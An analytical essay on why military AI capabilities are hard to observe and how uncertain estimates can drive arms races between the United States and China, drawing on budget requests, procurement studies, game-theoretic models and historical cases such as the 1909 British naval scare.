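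The Pentagon's request also includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but only people with security clearances can see the details, so outsiders know almost nothing about what the programme would do. Only $1.2 billion of the AI total is unexplained, so at least part of the $2.4 billion must be either inside one of the four listed items or missing from the total.

### What Congress has approved

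Congress had approved none of this money by mid-November 2026. The Pentagon put $1 billion of the DAWG request in its regular budget and the other $53.6 billion in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that reconciliation money suits technology that changes quickly because it can be spent over a longer period.

Many members of Congress disliked the arrangement. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a defence bill with $1 billion for DAWG, and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). By August no spending bill in either chamber included the reconciliation money (Washington Technology, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, 2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete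 Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion to mass-produce drones (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). The Senate's version, still a committee draft in mid-November, adds $3 billion for DAWG to the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

A Chinese official estimating DAWG's budget could therefore have used $54.6 billion in April, $1 billion in June and about $3 billion or $4 billion in November, all from public documents. The largest figure is the best evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but the smaller ones better indicate what it will be able to buy.

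Even an approved budget takes time to become weapons. An earlier reconciliation law, passed in 2025, gave the Pentagon about $150 billion. Almost a year later the department had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If DAWG received its full request and committed the money at the same rate, it would place about $27 billion of orders in the first year, and deliveries would come later.

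The Pentagon itself has not always known how many AI projects it has. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in February 2022 that the department had counted at least 685 as of April 2021. The count left out classified projects and those that units paid for from their operating budgets, so even a foreign intelligence service with full access to the Pentagon's files in 2021 would not have found a complete total. In a second report the next month, GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan with milestones for completing the inventory. A full list still would not have shown how much the Pentagon was spending on AI, because a "project" can be a trial by a small team or part of a major weapons programme.

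### What Chinese procurement notices reveal

China has no public budget line for military AI, so researchers try to estimate its spending from individual purchases. Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies publish some of their tenders and contract awards online. Researchers download these notices, search them for terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "machine learning", and read the results to remove false matches. They can then sort the purchases by use, identify the suppliers and add up the prices.

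The best-known study of this kind is *Harnessed Lightning*, which Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy published in 2021 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 0.5 per cent of the total. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software for predicting when equipment would need repair. The researchers estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment.

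That estimate is now several years old, and it never covered all military AI. The sample consisted of equipment contracts, so it would miss much of the research that military laboratories do themselves. It also excluded the most secret purchases, which Chinese units do not advertise. Those purchases are likely to include the weapons a rival would most like to know about, while warehouse software is more likely to be advertised.

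Estimates of military AI spending depend more on how much of it is secret than on how accurately researchers read public contract notices. Suppose researchers find AI contracts worth $100 million in a year. If half of all AI spending is secret, the real total is $200 million. If nine-tenths is secret, it is $1 billion. Researchers cannot tell from the notices which share is right.

Researchers can also overcount military AI. Chinese suppliers have a commercial reason to call a product "intelligent" when the military wants intelligent equipment, and American companies have a similar reason to call ordinary software AI. A keyword search will pick up these products, and the researcher has to judge from a short description how much AI each one contains.

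CSET's later studies are more useful for learning who supplies the Chinese military and what it wants than for estimating its spending. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 that won more than one contract, nearly three-quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, many of them young. An intelligence service that watched only China's large state-owned arms companies would have missed much of this work.

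*China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in 2026, is based on requests for proposals rather than contract awards. Requests appear earlier than awards and often describe what the buyer wants in more detail. But an officer may write one after reading about a technology, in the hope that somebody can build it. An award is better evidence that a supplier exists, although it does not show that the product arrived or worked.

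The $1.6 billion for China in *Harnessed Lightning* and the Pentagon's $13.4 billion measure different things, so the eightfold gap between them is worthless as a comparison of the two countries' spending. The Chinese figure covers AI-related purchases in 2020, while the American one is a request made five years later, mostly for aircraft. Nobody has published a count of both countries that uses the same definition for the same year and includes secret programmes. Until someone does, claims that one country outspends the other on military AI should be treated with great caution.

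### Silos and software

Analysts can observe some weapons directly instead of estimating them from spending. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 suspected missile silos under construction near the Chinese city of Yumen. They could not tell how many would ever hold a missile, but each silo can hold only one at a time, so the count gave them an upper limit on the number of missiles the silos could hold at once. Silos also take months to build and stay in place, which gives analysts time to check.

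Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They focus on the danger of racing to build AI more capable than humans, but the point also holds for much simpler military systems. A trained AI model is a file of numbers that an engineer can copy to one drone or ten thousand, so a count of drones gives only the maximum number that could be carrying it.

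A drone's software can also change in ways a camera would not detect. A drone that needs a pilot to choose its target could get an update that lets it choose for itself. The Pentagon plans for frequent changes like this. Whitney said of the DAWG money that "it's not that you're buying one set baseline", and described the purchases as an incremental capability. An estimate of such a drone's performance could be out of date within weeks, while a destroyer's guns and hull change slowly enough for a reference book to stay useful.

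The third difficulty is that much of the technology is dual-use. An army can adapt a civilian model, in which case the expensive original training, the part outsiders could have watched, happens at a company with civilian customers. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had done this with Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. They adapted it to gather and process intelligence and called the result ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them.

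Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. Without it, there would have been little to find, since adapting a small model takes far less computing power than training a large one. The paper was also weak evidence of a weapon, because it showed that a few researchers had built something but not whether any military unit had used it. A rival that counts every such paper as a programme will badly overestimate how many exist, but if it waits to see the software in service, it may not find out until a war.

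### What the visible signs leave out

Data centres are probably the best physical evidence of a country's capacity to develop AI. The largest need their own power lines and cooling equipment, which are visible in satellite images, and analysts can use these to estimate roughly how many chips a site could run. The images do not show what the chips are used for. A military project might use a small share of a commercial centre for a month and leave no trace outside the building.

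American plans would make military computing harder to identify. The $46 billion request includes large government-owned centres, but also facilities owned and run by contractors, regional centres near military commands, and small computing units in containers. A contractor's site may look like any other data centre, and containers can be moved. China could make similar arrangements with its own technology companies.

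Only a few companies make advanced chips, so trade records and production figures can put a rough ceiling on how much computing a country could do, not counting smuggled chips or computing its companies rent abroad. This ceiling matters most for the largest models and much less for a drone, which may need only a cheap chip to recognise a tank. A country with few advanced chips could also give its army priority over civilian users. Two countries with the same number of chips could get very different results, depending on their engineers and data.

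Contracts identify suppliers and sometimes prices, but the price of software is a poor guide to its military value. A cheap program that helps every artillery unit find targets faster may matter more than an expensive one that commanders do not trust. Some AI reaches the armed forces without a separate contract, as an update to equipment they already own.

Exercises come closer to showing performance, because observers may see whether drones keep formation or find a target. But observers usually cannot tell how much of this the software did. A human may have been flying the drones by remote control, or the organisers may have told the operators in advance where the targets would be. An army can also leave its best systems at home, or fail on purpose at something it does well. Foreign intelligence services can learn more by intercepting radio signals between drones and their operators, but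 more autonomous drones may send fewer signals to intercept.

Parades are the least informative of these signs because the government staging them chooses everything spectators see. Even if every drone in the September 2025 Beijing parade was a working aircraft rather than a mock-up, the display was evidence of Chinese progress in aircraft design, not autonomy.

If a company wins a contract for target-recognition software, its engineers publish papers on the subject and a unit then trains with new drones, an analyst can be fairly confident that a programme exists. Even together, these signs leave a wide range of possible performance, from software that works only on a clear day to software that can find a camouflaged launcher in fog, and that range matters to a government deciding how many defences to buy.

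### What the owner does not know

Even the owner of an AI system, who has its code, its test results and the people who built it, may be wrong about how it will perform in war. Software that learns from examples works best in situations that resemble those examples. Peacetime provides few examples of wartime conditions, and the enemy will try to create situations unlike those the software was trained on.

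Paul Scharre describes a small example of this in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, with US Marines walking around it. On the seventh day they asked the Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight Marines. It had learned to recognise people walking, and the engineers did not know how limited it was until somebody tried to defeat it.

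Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets had done well under ideal conditions but was right only about a quarter of the time when tested on images from a different angle (Defense One). The program's own estimate of its accuracy was about 90 per cent. An officer who relied on that estimate would have badly misjudged the program, and so would a foreign government whose spies had stolen it.

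Better testing can reduce these errors, and both failures appeared in tests, where they did no harm. But an army can test only against the countermeasures it has thought of, and the civilian tests it might borrow are also flawed. Rendall and colleagues call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often wrong, citing research on weaknesses in the standard tests.

Espionage or disclosure could reveal only part of what a rival would need to know about military AI. A government that opened its entire programme to a rival could show how many systems it had and how they had performed in trials, but not how they would perform in a war, because it could not reliably predict that itself. Both governments would have to guess, and their guesses might differ. Rendall and colleagues warn that two sides could go to war, each believing that it had a good chance of winning.

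### Is AI uniquely opaque?

Older weapons have also performed worse than their owners expected. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy took many months of combat to accept and fix the faults. Unlike the torpedo, AI runs on software whose performance can change from one update to the next. Cyber weapons and electronic warfare share this trait, so they make a fairer comparison.

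Cyber weapons are in some ways harder to observe than AI. They too are software that anyone with the files can copy, and they need no drone, factory or large data centre. Many depend on a flaw in the target's computers that the target has not discovered. Displaying such a weapon would be self-defeating, since the rival could look for the flaw and repair it. Drones that recognise tanks can still work after being displayed, because the display doesn't change what tanks look like, although the rival may start to disguise them. States can therefore advertise military AI more freely than cyber weapons.

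Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to jam or deceive an enemy's equipment. Armies save some radar and jamming settings for wartime so that enemies cannot record them and prepare a response. Performance can also change quickly once fighting starts. Daniel Patt, a former DARPA official, told Congress in March 2024 that when Ukraine first fired American Excalibur shells, which steer by satellite signals, about 70 per cent hit their targets. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming, 6 per cent did. American officials knew exactly how many shells they had supplied, but that number was almost no help in predicting how the shells would perform.

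Commercial AI gives outsiders a fairly good idea of what a rival's engineers know how to build. Researchers at commercial laboratories and universities publish many of their methods, and several Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download. An American official can run one of these models and measure what it does, but cannot do the same with a Chinese jammer. No comparable civilian market shows what a country's best torpedo or stealth coating can do.

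Published models give an incomplete picture of a country's military AI. A downloaded model shows the starting point, but the military version may differ because of secret training data, links to weapons and sensors, or rules about when an operator must approve an attack. A company may also withhold its best model. When an American company publishes a model, other countries can use it too, so American officials have to consider that any rival may already be doing so.

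Military AI is therefore partly countable and not uniquely opaque. Analysts can count many of the drones, estimate the computing power and test the civilian models. They have the most trouble finding out which of these an army has combined and how well the combination works against an enemy that fights back, so they have a great deal of evidence that a rival could build a dangerous system but much less about whether it has. Civilian progress widens this gap, because each new commercial model adds to what a rival might be able to do, even if its army has done nothing.

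## How an uncertain estimate becomes a belief about intentions

A rough estimate of a rival's forces does harm only when somebody treats it as evidence of the rival's intentions. High spending on drones seems more likely to come from a state that plans to attack than from one that fears attack, so a high estimate makes the rival look hostile. If the rival only wants security, the estimate has caused a false alarm.

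A small game shows how common false alarms have to be before two security-seeking states arm against each other. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### A game with two states

Two states each decide whether to build a new weapon or restrain, without seeing what the other has decided. A hostile state always builds. A security-seeking state values the possible outcomes like this:

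| Its own choice | If the rival restrains | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Build | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraining is worth 3p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is more than one half.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is hostile, and knows nothing else about it. If security-seeking states show restraint, each expects a 60 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. That is high enough to make restraint worthwhile, so two security-seeking states can both show restraint even though each thinks the other may well be hostile.

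Each state also has an intelligence service that reports the rival's spending as either high or normal. The service reports high spending for 90 per cent of hostile states and for a share f of security-seeking ones, so f is the false-alarm rate. The two services make mistakes independently, and neither state sees the other's report.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the reports are useful. Of 100 possible rivals, 60 are security-seeking and 40 hostile. The service reports high spending for 36 of the hostile ones and 3 of the others, so a rival with a high estimate is hostile in 92 per cent of cases, and the state builds. A normal estimate leaves 57 security-seeking rivals and 4 hostile ones, which makes the rival 93 per cent likely to be security-seeking. But even a security-seeking rival will build if its own service has raised a false alarm, so the chance that it restrains is 93 per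 cent multiplied by 95 per cent, or about 89 per cent. For any false-alarm rate, the chance of restraint after a normal estimate is

[0.6(1 − f) ÷ (0.6(1 − f) + 0.04)] × (1 − f).

The part in square brackets is the chance that the rival is security-seeking, and the final (1 − f) is the chance that it has not received a false alarm.

When both states are security-seeking, at least one of them builds if either state's intelligence service misjudges the other's intentions. If each service makes this mistake with probability f, the probability that at least one state builds is 1 − (1 − f)², which is about 10 per cent when f is 5 per cent and 36 per cent when f is 20 per cent.

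At a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, a state that receives a normal estimate is still 88 per cent sure that its rival is security-seeking. But half of all security-seeking rivals will have received a false alarm and will build, so the chance of restraint is only 44 per cent. The state therefore builds against a rival that it believes to be peaceful, because it fears that the rival has received a false alarm. This happens whenever the false-alarm rate is between about 44 and 60 per cent.

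Above 60 per cent, restraint is possible again because the estimate is too unreliable to act on. At 70 per cent, 42 of every 78 rivals given a high estimate are security-seeking. If both states ignore the reports, neither builds.

| False-alarm rate | Chance that the rival restrains after a normal estimate | Cases in which at least one of two security-seeking states builds | Average payoff to a security-seeking state |
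|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 60 per cent | 0 | 1.80 |
| 5 per cent | 89 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.04 |
| 20 per cent | 74 per cent | 36 per cent | 1.73 |
| 40 per cent | 54 per cent | 64 per cent | 1.39 |
| 50 per cent | 44 per cent at most | 100 per cent | 1.00 |
| 70 per cent | 82 per cent | 0 | 1.80 |

The first row gives the chance without any report. The last column covers meetings with both kinds of rival and assumes that security-seeking states show restraint whenever each can expect the other to do the same. An accurate estimate raises the average payoff because it lets a state arm against most of its hostile rivals. But when the false-alarm rate is between about 16 and 60 per cent, the state would be better off with no estimate.

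An estimate that is too poor to act on can still do harm if officials trust it. Suppose two security-seeking states both think the false-alarm rate is 20 per cent when it is really 70 per cent. Each will build after every high estimate, so at least one builds in 91 per cent of cases and both build in 49 per cent. If they had known how poor their intelligence was, they could have ignored it.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) describe a similar effect in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, using a game where one state moves first and the other sees its move imperfectly. Under some conditions, the second state is most likely to respond aggressively when errors in what it sees are neither rare nor common. They call this the "so-so signals are worst" effect and credit it to the political scientist James Fearon.

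In this game, building is always the best reply to a rival that is certain to build, so both states may build at any false-alarm rate if each expects the other to. Good intelligence therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Whether states are more likely to build with an estimate than without one also depends on how suspicious they are to begin with. If each thought there was a 55 per cent chance that the other was hostile, then without an estimate both would build. Reports with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would allow two security-seeking states to hold back in 90 per cent of cases.

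### Why a build-up looks hostile

In the game, an estimate that may be wrong makes a state suspicious. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that a perfectly accurate report of a build-up can also make a rational observer more afraid. Each state in Kydd's model knows its own aims and has private, error-prone intelligence about the other's, so some security-seeking states trust their rival while others fear it. Both states can build arms and attack over two rounds, and the one that attacks first has an advantage.

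In one outcome of the model, greedy states and fearful security seekers build, while trusting security seekers do not. An observer who sees a rival build can therefore rule out the trusting type, which is the most harmless. Suppose that of 100 possible rivals, 40 are greedy, 20 are fearful and 40 are trusting. Of the 60 that build, 40 are greedy, so the chance that a rival is greedy rises from 40 to 67 per cent once it starts building. Even an unbiased observer should be more worried after seeing a build-up.

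Restraint can reassure a rival for the same reason. Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms racing and war would be very costly, are especially likely to show that they are peaceful by not building weapons. The gesture must carry some risk, because an aggressive state would also make a concession of no military value. But if the gesture is too risky, a peaceful state will not make it. Governments have few suitable gestures in military AI, because a government that deletes a targeting program cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

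Kydd later showed how such gestures can start cooperation between states that mistrust each other. In his model, two states play the same game twice. A security-seeking state that holds back in the first round learns whether the other does too, and if the other does not, the first state can build in the second round. This chance to learn can make holding back worth the risk even when the states mistrust each other too much to do so in a single-round game.

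In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd argued that spirals between two security-seeking states are probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially when information is good. In the invented game, too, nearly every mutual build-up involves at least one hostile state when intelligence is good. Two security-seeking states account for less than 1 per cent of mutual build-ups when the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, about 2 per cent when it is 20 per cent, and 36 per cent when it is 50 per cent.

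### Mistakes that the other side cannot see

Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that Kydd's conclusion about spirals may not hold when rivals meet repeatedly. In their model, states repeat a game in which one moves first and a peaceful move sometimes looks aggressive to the other, but never the reverse. Each state cares only about the current round but remembers what it has seen of the other.

Two security-seeking states eventually settle into peace if both know when one has misread the other. If state A shows restraint but state B mistakes this for a build-up, B may eventually become suspicious enough to build up its own arms. But A knows about the mistake, so it does not conclude that B is hostile. A continues to show restraint until B sees it correctly.

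When A does not know about B's mistake, the same two states can become trapped in an arms race. B builds because of the misreading. A sees only that B has built, decides that B is probably hostile and builds in return, which B takes as confirmation. Under the conditions Acemoglu and Wolitzky set out, a single error in the first round is enough to make both states build forever.

Reducing errors does not necessarily solve this problem, because when errors are rare, an apparent build-up is stronger evidence of hostility and each mistake does more damage. In a version of the model where each generation of leaders remembers only the other side's latest move, conflict breaks out and ends repeatedly. The share of time two peaceful states spend in conflict does not fall to zero, however rare the errors become.

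The private version fits military spending better, since a government rarely knows what a rival's analysts have concluded about its budget. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that mistakes are also more likely where military actions are hard to observe, as with covert and cyber operations. Software updates to drones are probably another such case. If Chinese analysts mistook a routine American update for one that gave drones a new ability to choose targets, the Pentagon could explain the update only if it knew about the mistake.

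### Races without false alarms

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that two states can end up in an arms race even if neither has received a false alarm. Each government in their model knows how willing it is to build a weapon, which depends on the expense, domestic politics and the leader's own priorities, but it doesn't know how willing the other is. Most governments would prefer that neither side built, but all of them would rather build than be the only one without the weapon. A few are so willing that they will build whatever the rival does.

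The fear of meeting one of these few can spread to all the others. In another invented example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, getting ahead of the rival is worth 1, and falling behind means a loss of 12.

1. Governments with a cost below 1 build in any case. They make up 10 per cent of the total.
2. The others therefore face at least a 10 per cent chance that the rival will build. Building is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.1, so every government with a cost below 2.1 builds.
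3. The chance that the rival builds is now 21 per cent, which raises the limit to 3.3. It then rises to 4.6, 6.1, 7.7 and 9.5, and finally passes 10.

Every government ends up building, although nine in ten would have preferred mutual restraint. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this is the only possible outcome whenever F(c) × d is at least as large as c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of governments with a cost below c and d is the loss from falling behind. The result holds even if governments that want to build regardless are extremely rare. The process stops only if low-cost governments are scarce enough. If civilian AI makes military systems cheap to build, low-cost governments become more common and the condition is easier to meet.

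In this model, uncertainty about motives alone drives the arms race, and the states observe nothing about each other's spending. Publishing a budget would help only if it revealed how much a government wanted the weapon. But Baliga and Sjöström find that the fear cannot spread if one government's preferences are common knowledge, so openness on one side might be enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result is less hopeful when mistrust is deeper. In their simplest model, a state that everyone knows to be peaceful will still build if it thinks its rival is probably hostile, and the rival, expecting this, will build too.

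Talking can also prevent the race, even though either side may lie. Baliga and Sjöström describe an outcome in which governments with fairly low costs send an aggressive message and all others send a conciliatory one, including the most determined builders, who hope the rival will stay unarmed. If both messages are aggressive, neither side builds, and if the messages differ, both do. After two conciliatory messages, only the most determined governments build. When such governments are rare, the chance of a race falls almost to zero.

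Baliga and Sjöström warn that talk would not solve the problem if the cause were a faulty warning system, as in an earlier model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Their results therefore give little reason to expect talk to help states that misread each other's budgets. They also assume that mutual distrust causes arms races, so their model cannot show how many real races began that way.

Opacity can even reduce arming. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) consider a strong country that may attack a weak one, which may try to acquire advanced weapons. Inspectors can find out cheaply and without error whether it has them. Some leaders of the strong country would attack only if they knew that the weak one was unarmed, so compulsory inspections give the weak country a strong reason to arm. If its forces stay secret, the strong country's doubt may deter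 an attack without the weak country having to buy weapons, and both countries can be better off. However, the strong country sometimes attacks a rival that turns out to be armed. The model assumes one great power whose weapons are already known, so it fits the United States and China poorly. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) adds that the value of ambiguity depends partly on how accurate the adversaries' intelligence is.

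### How officials read the evidence

All these models assume that governments draw the right conclusions from what they see. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis gave several reasons why they often do not. People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. They see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is, and they overestimate how much of it has to do with them.

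These mistakes are easy to make about military AI. China's military AI contracts are spread across many suppliers, and many of the purchases may each reflect the needs of a single unit. An American analyst who is already worried about China could easily read them as part of a national plan. A Chinese analyst could likewise read the huge American drone request of April 2026 as a schedule for war, when the Pentagon's choice of budget procedure partly explains it.

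*The Damocles Delusion* presents evidence that a state's own strength can make its leaders feel more threatened. In American experiments, people saw more threat when they thought of their country's power as rising than when they thought of it as declining. Among Russian elites, a sense of Russian power predicted threat perception more consistently than competing explanations did. An analysis of American diplomatic documents from the Cold War also links a sense of American power to perceptions of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If this is right, a military build-up may alarm the state that is arming as well as its rival.

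Officials can also deliberately exaggerate a threat as a precaution. A defence planner who may have to fight a rival has good reason to prepare for more than the most likely case. In the invented game, this amounts to reporting high spending on weaker evidence. Suppose the intelligence service cuts the share of hostile states it misses from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but its false alarms rise from 20 to 50 per cent. A rival reported to be spending normally is now 97 per cent likely to be peaceful. If both services do this, however, each state must expect the other to be falsely alarmed half the time, so both always build. Under the old standard, two security-seeking states would both have held back in 64 per cent of cases.

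Bureaucratic interests can push estimates in the same direction. An air force that wants more drones benefits from a report that the rival has many. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, the US Air Force expected more Soviet missiles than the Army and Navy did. Intelligence agencies also have a reason to prefer high estimates, because missing a surprise attack can lead to a public inquiry. A false alarm is much less likely to embarrass anyone, since the rival may respond by building more weapons, which makes the estimate look right.

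But organisations sometimes prefer low figures. In 1967 the CIA analyst Sam Adams argued that enemy forces in Vietnam were far larger than the American military command admitted. He accused the command of holding down the total because a higher figure would have undermined its claims of progress. An agency's bias therefore depends on what the estimate will be used to justify. In military AI, a service asking for new drones gains from a high estimate of a rival country's drones, while a service defending its existing tanks and ships may prefer a low one.

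Discussing an estimate in a committee may not correct it. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his colleagues, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve significantly higher than individuals did, and changed their assessments less after receiving new information. Resolve is not the same as hostility, since a frightened state can also be determined. Still, if groups treat estimates of intentions in the same way, an early mistake could persist despite much later evidence.

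### Experiments in China and the United States

People often suggest that officials look at their own forces from the rival's point of view. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this idea in a 2024 article in *World Politics*. They ran parallel survey experiments with members of the public in China and the United States, and prompted some participants to consider the other country's perspective. They then compared these participants with the rest to see whether the exercise changed their views.

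Participants in both countries showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma. Considering the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had expected, and its effect depended on what people already believed. Imagining the rival's position may make participants more sympathetic if they think the rival is frightened, but more hostile if they think it wants to dominate, because they will imagine those ambitions more vividly.

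The experiment is good evidence that these ways of thinking exist in both countries, but its participants do not set military budgets. Officials have more information and practice, but they also have careers and budgets to protect. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) uses behavioural research to compare how Americans and Chinese judge situations and other people's views. She wants American officials to understand Chinese patterns of thinking better, so that they do not assume their counterparts reason as they do. She also cautions that perspective-taking and empathy are not straightforward remedies for misperception.

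Ordinary people's fears can affect policy, and sometimes those fears come from messages meant for somebody else. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research on Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio in the late 2000s. The broadcasts contained nationalist material for a Serbian audience, but they led Croatians in these villages to vote more for extreme Croatian nationalist parties. When the same researchers played the stations to Croatian students, the students' anti-Serb feeling rose. An American official who exaggerates the Chinese threat to win military funding from Congress may have a similar effect on listeners in Beijing.

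### When leaders discount the estimate, and when fear is justified

Intelligence estimates may matter less to political leaders than this account implies. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo used about 30,000 archival documents to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged intentions, both in Britain's assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and in American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. The agencies gave most weight to the adversary's weapons and forces. Leaders relied more on their own expectations and on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored the adversary's costly military actions.

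This weakens the link between an estimate of spending and a decision to build. A president who trusts a rival after meeting him may disregard an alarming report, and one who already distrusts him may not need it. But defence ministries and legislatures choose most weapons programmes, and they use the agencies' estimates to do so. Opacity is therefore more likely to affect what a military buys than whether its government seeks a summit.

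Intelligence agencies are most familiar with counting weapons, but counting drones reveals little about the software inside them. Agencies may fall back on published research, procurement notices and speeches, which are likely to look much the same whether a state is frightened or aggressive. This similarity produces false alarms, in which an agency mistakes a frightened state for an aggressive one. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate, because measuring it would require knowing which states were hostile.

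Some fears are correct. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, three in four high estimates in the invented game concern a hostile state, so building is the sensible response. A government that dismissed every alarming report as a misunderstanding would repeat the British mistake of the 1930s. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that if China is greedy rather than insecure, the standard advice is for the United States to strengthen its military advantages.

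It is unclear which description fits the United States and China. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, expresses doubt that either government's intentions are defensive. If both want to dominate the region, more accurate estimates might change the size of their build-ups but would not remove the reason for them.

States may arm even when they have complete information about each other. In Fearon's model of such rivals, both sides arm until neither can gain by attacking, or they fight at the outset if reaching that point would cost too much. There would be good evidence that secrecy caused a build-up if a government armed because of an estimate, later learned that the estimate was wrong, and then changed its plans.

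## What happened when earlier weapons programmes were hidden

Historians can look for such evidence in older rivalries, because they can compare what a government believed its rival had with later counts of what the rival really had. The best-documented cases are Britain's estimates of the German navy before the First World War and American estimates of Soviet forces during the Cold War.

### The British naval scare of 1909

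Germany normally built its warships to a timetable published in law, but in the autumn of 1908 the navy quietly promised contracts for two dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, to shipyards in Hamburg and Danzig. This was several months before the official date of 1 April 1909, and before the German parliament had voted the money.

Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* shows from the papers of the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, that the news soon reached London. In October, Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed a newspaper report of the contracts. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers, went to inspect the Danzig yard for the Admiralty. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. He also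 reported that Krupp, which made most of Germany's naval guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a whole year.

The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain. It now calculated that Germany would have 17, or even 21 if it ordered the next year's ships early as well. These figures assumed that German yards were as fast as Britain's and that Germany would finish early any ship it began early. Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. An Admiralty report put Britain's maximum at six a year.

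Germany actually had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, and did not reach 21 until after the war had begun. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval ministry, admitted to parliament at the end of March 1909 that the reports about the contracts were correct. He said he had placed the orders early to get a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started work to avoid dismissing workmen. Neither ship entered service early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and partly because the armour usually arrived late. British visitors had admired the workshops without learning about these delays.

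The forecast of 17 ships was seven too high. Three of those seven came from expecting Germany to keep to its published timetable, not from secrecy.

Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908, and its programme for 1909 grew to eight. The government called four of the eight "contingent", meaning it would build them only if it had to. In a parliamentary question printed in Hansard (1911), the MP Robert Harcourt recalled the prime minister explaining that the government had sought these four only because Germany might have 17 ships instead of 13. By that account, up to half of the 1909 programme was due to the false forecast.

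Even half may be an overestimate. British admirals had been pressing for more money since December 1907, and one of them promised to support a large programme in September 1908, a month before Heath's report on the contracts. By the time the government confirmed the contingent ships in July 1909, Austria-Hungary and Italy were also planning dreadnoughts, which mattered because Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined.

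Some accounts blame the arms trade. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, from Arming All Sides, describes how Herbert Mulliner, whose Coventry factory was short of orders, began warning the Admiralty about Krupp in 1906. Seligmann replies that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit, and already knew from its own sources that Krupp was expanding. But the Admiralty relied heavily on Dawson, whose company also stood to profit.

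Tirpitz's explanation was largely true, but it did not calm the scare. Germany had placed two contracts early, and he had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so British leaders no longer believed him. Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

### The bomber and missile gaps, 1955 to 1961

In the mid-1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range bombers. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, foreign guests saw more of the new Soviet heavy bombers than they had thought existed, apparently because some flew past twice. American estimators projected a fleet of several hundred by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress voted the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The Soviet Union built only a fraction of the projected fleet.

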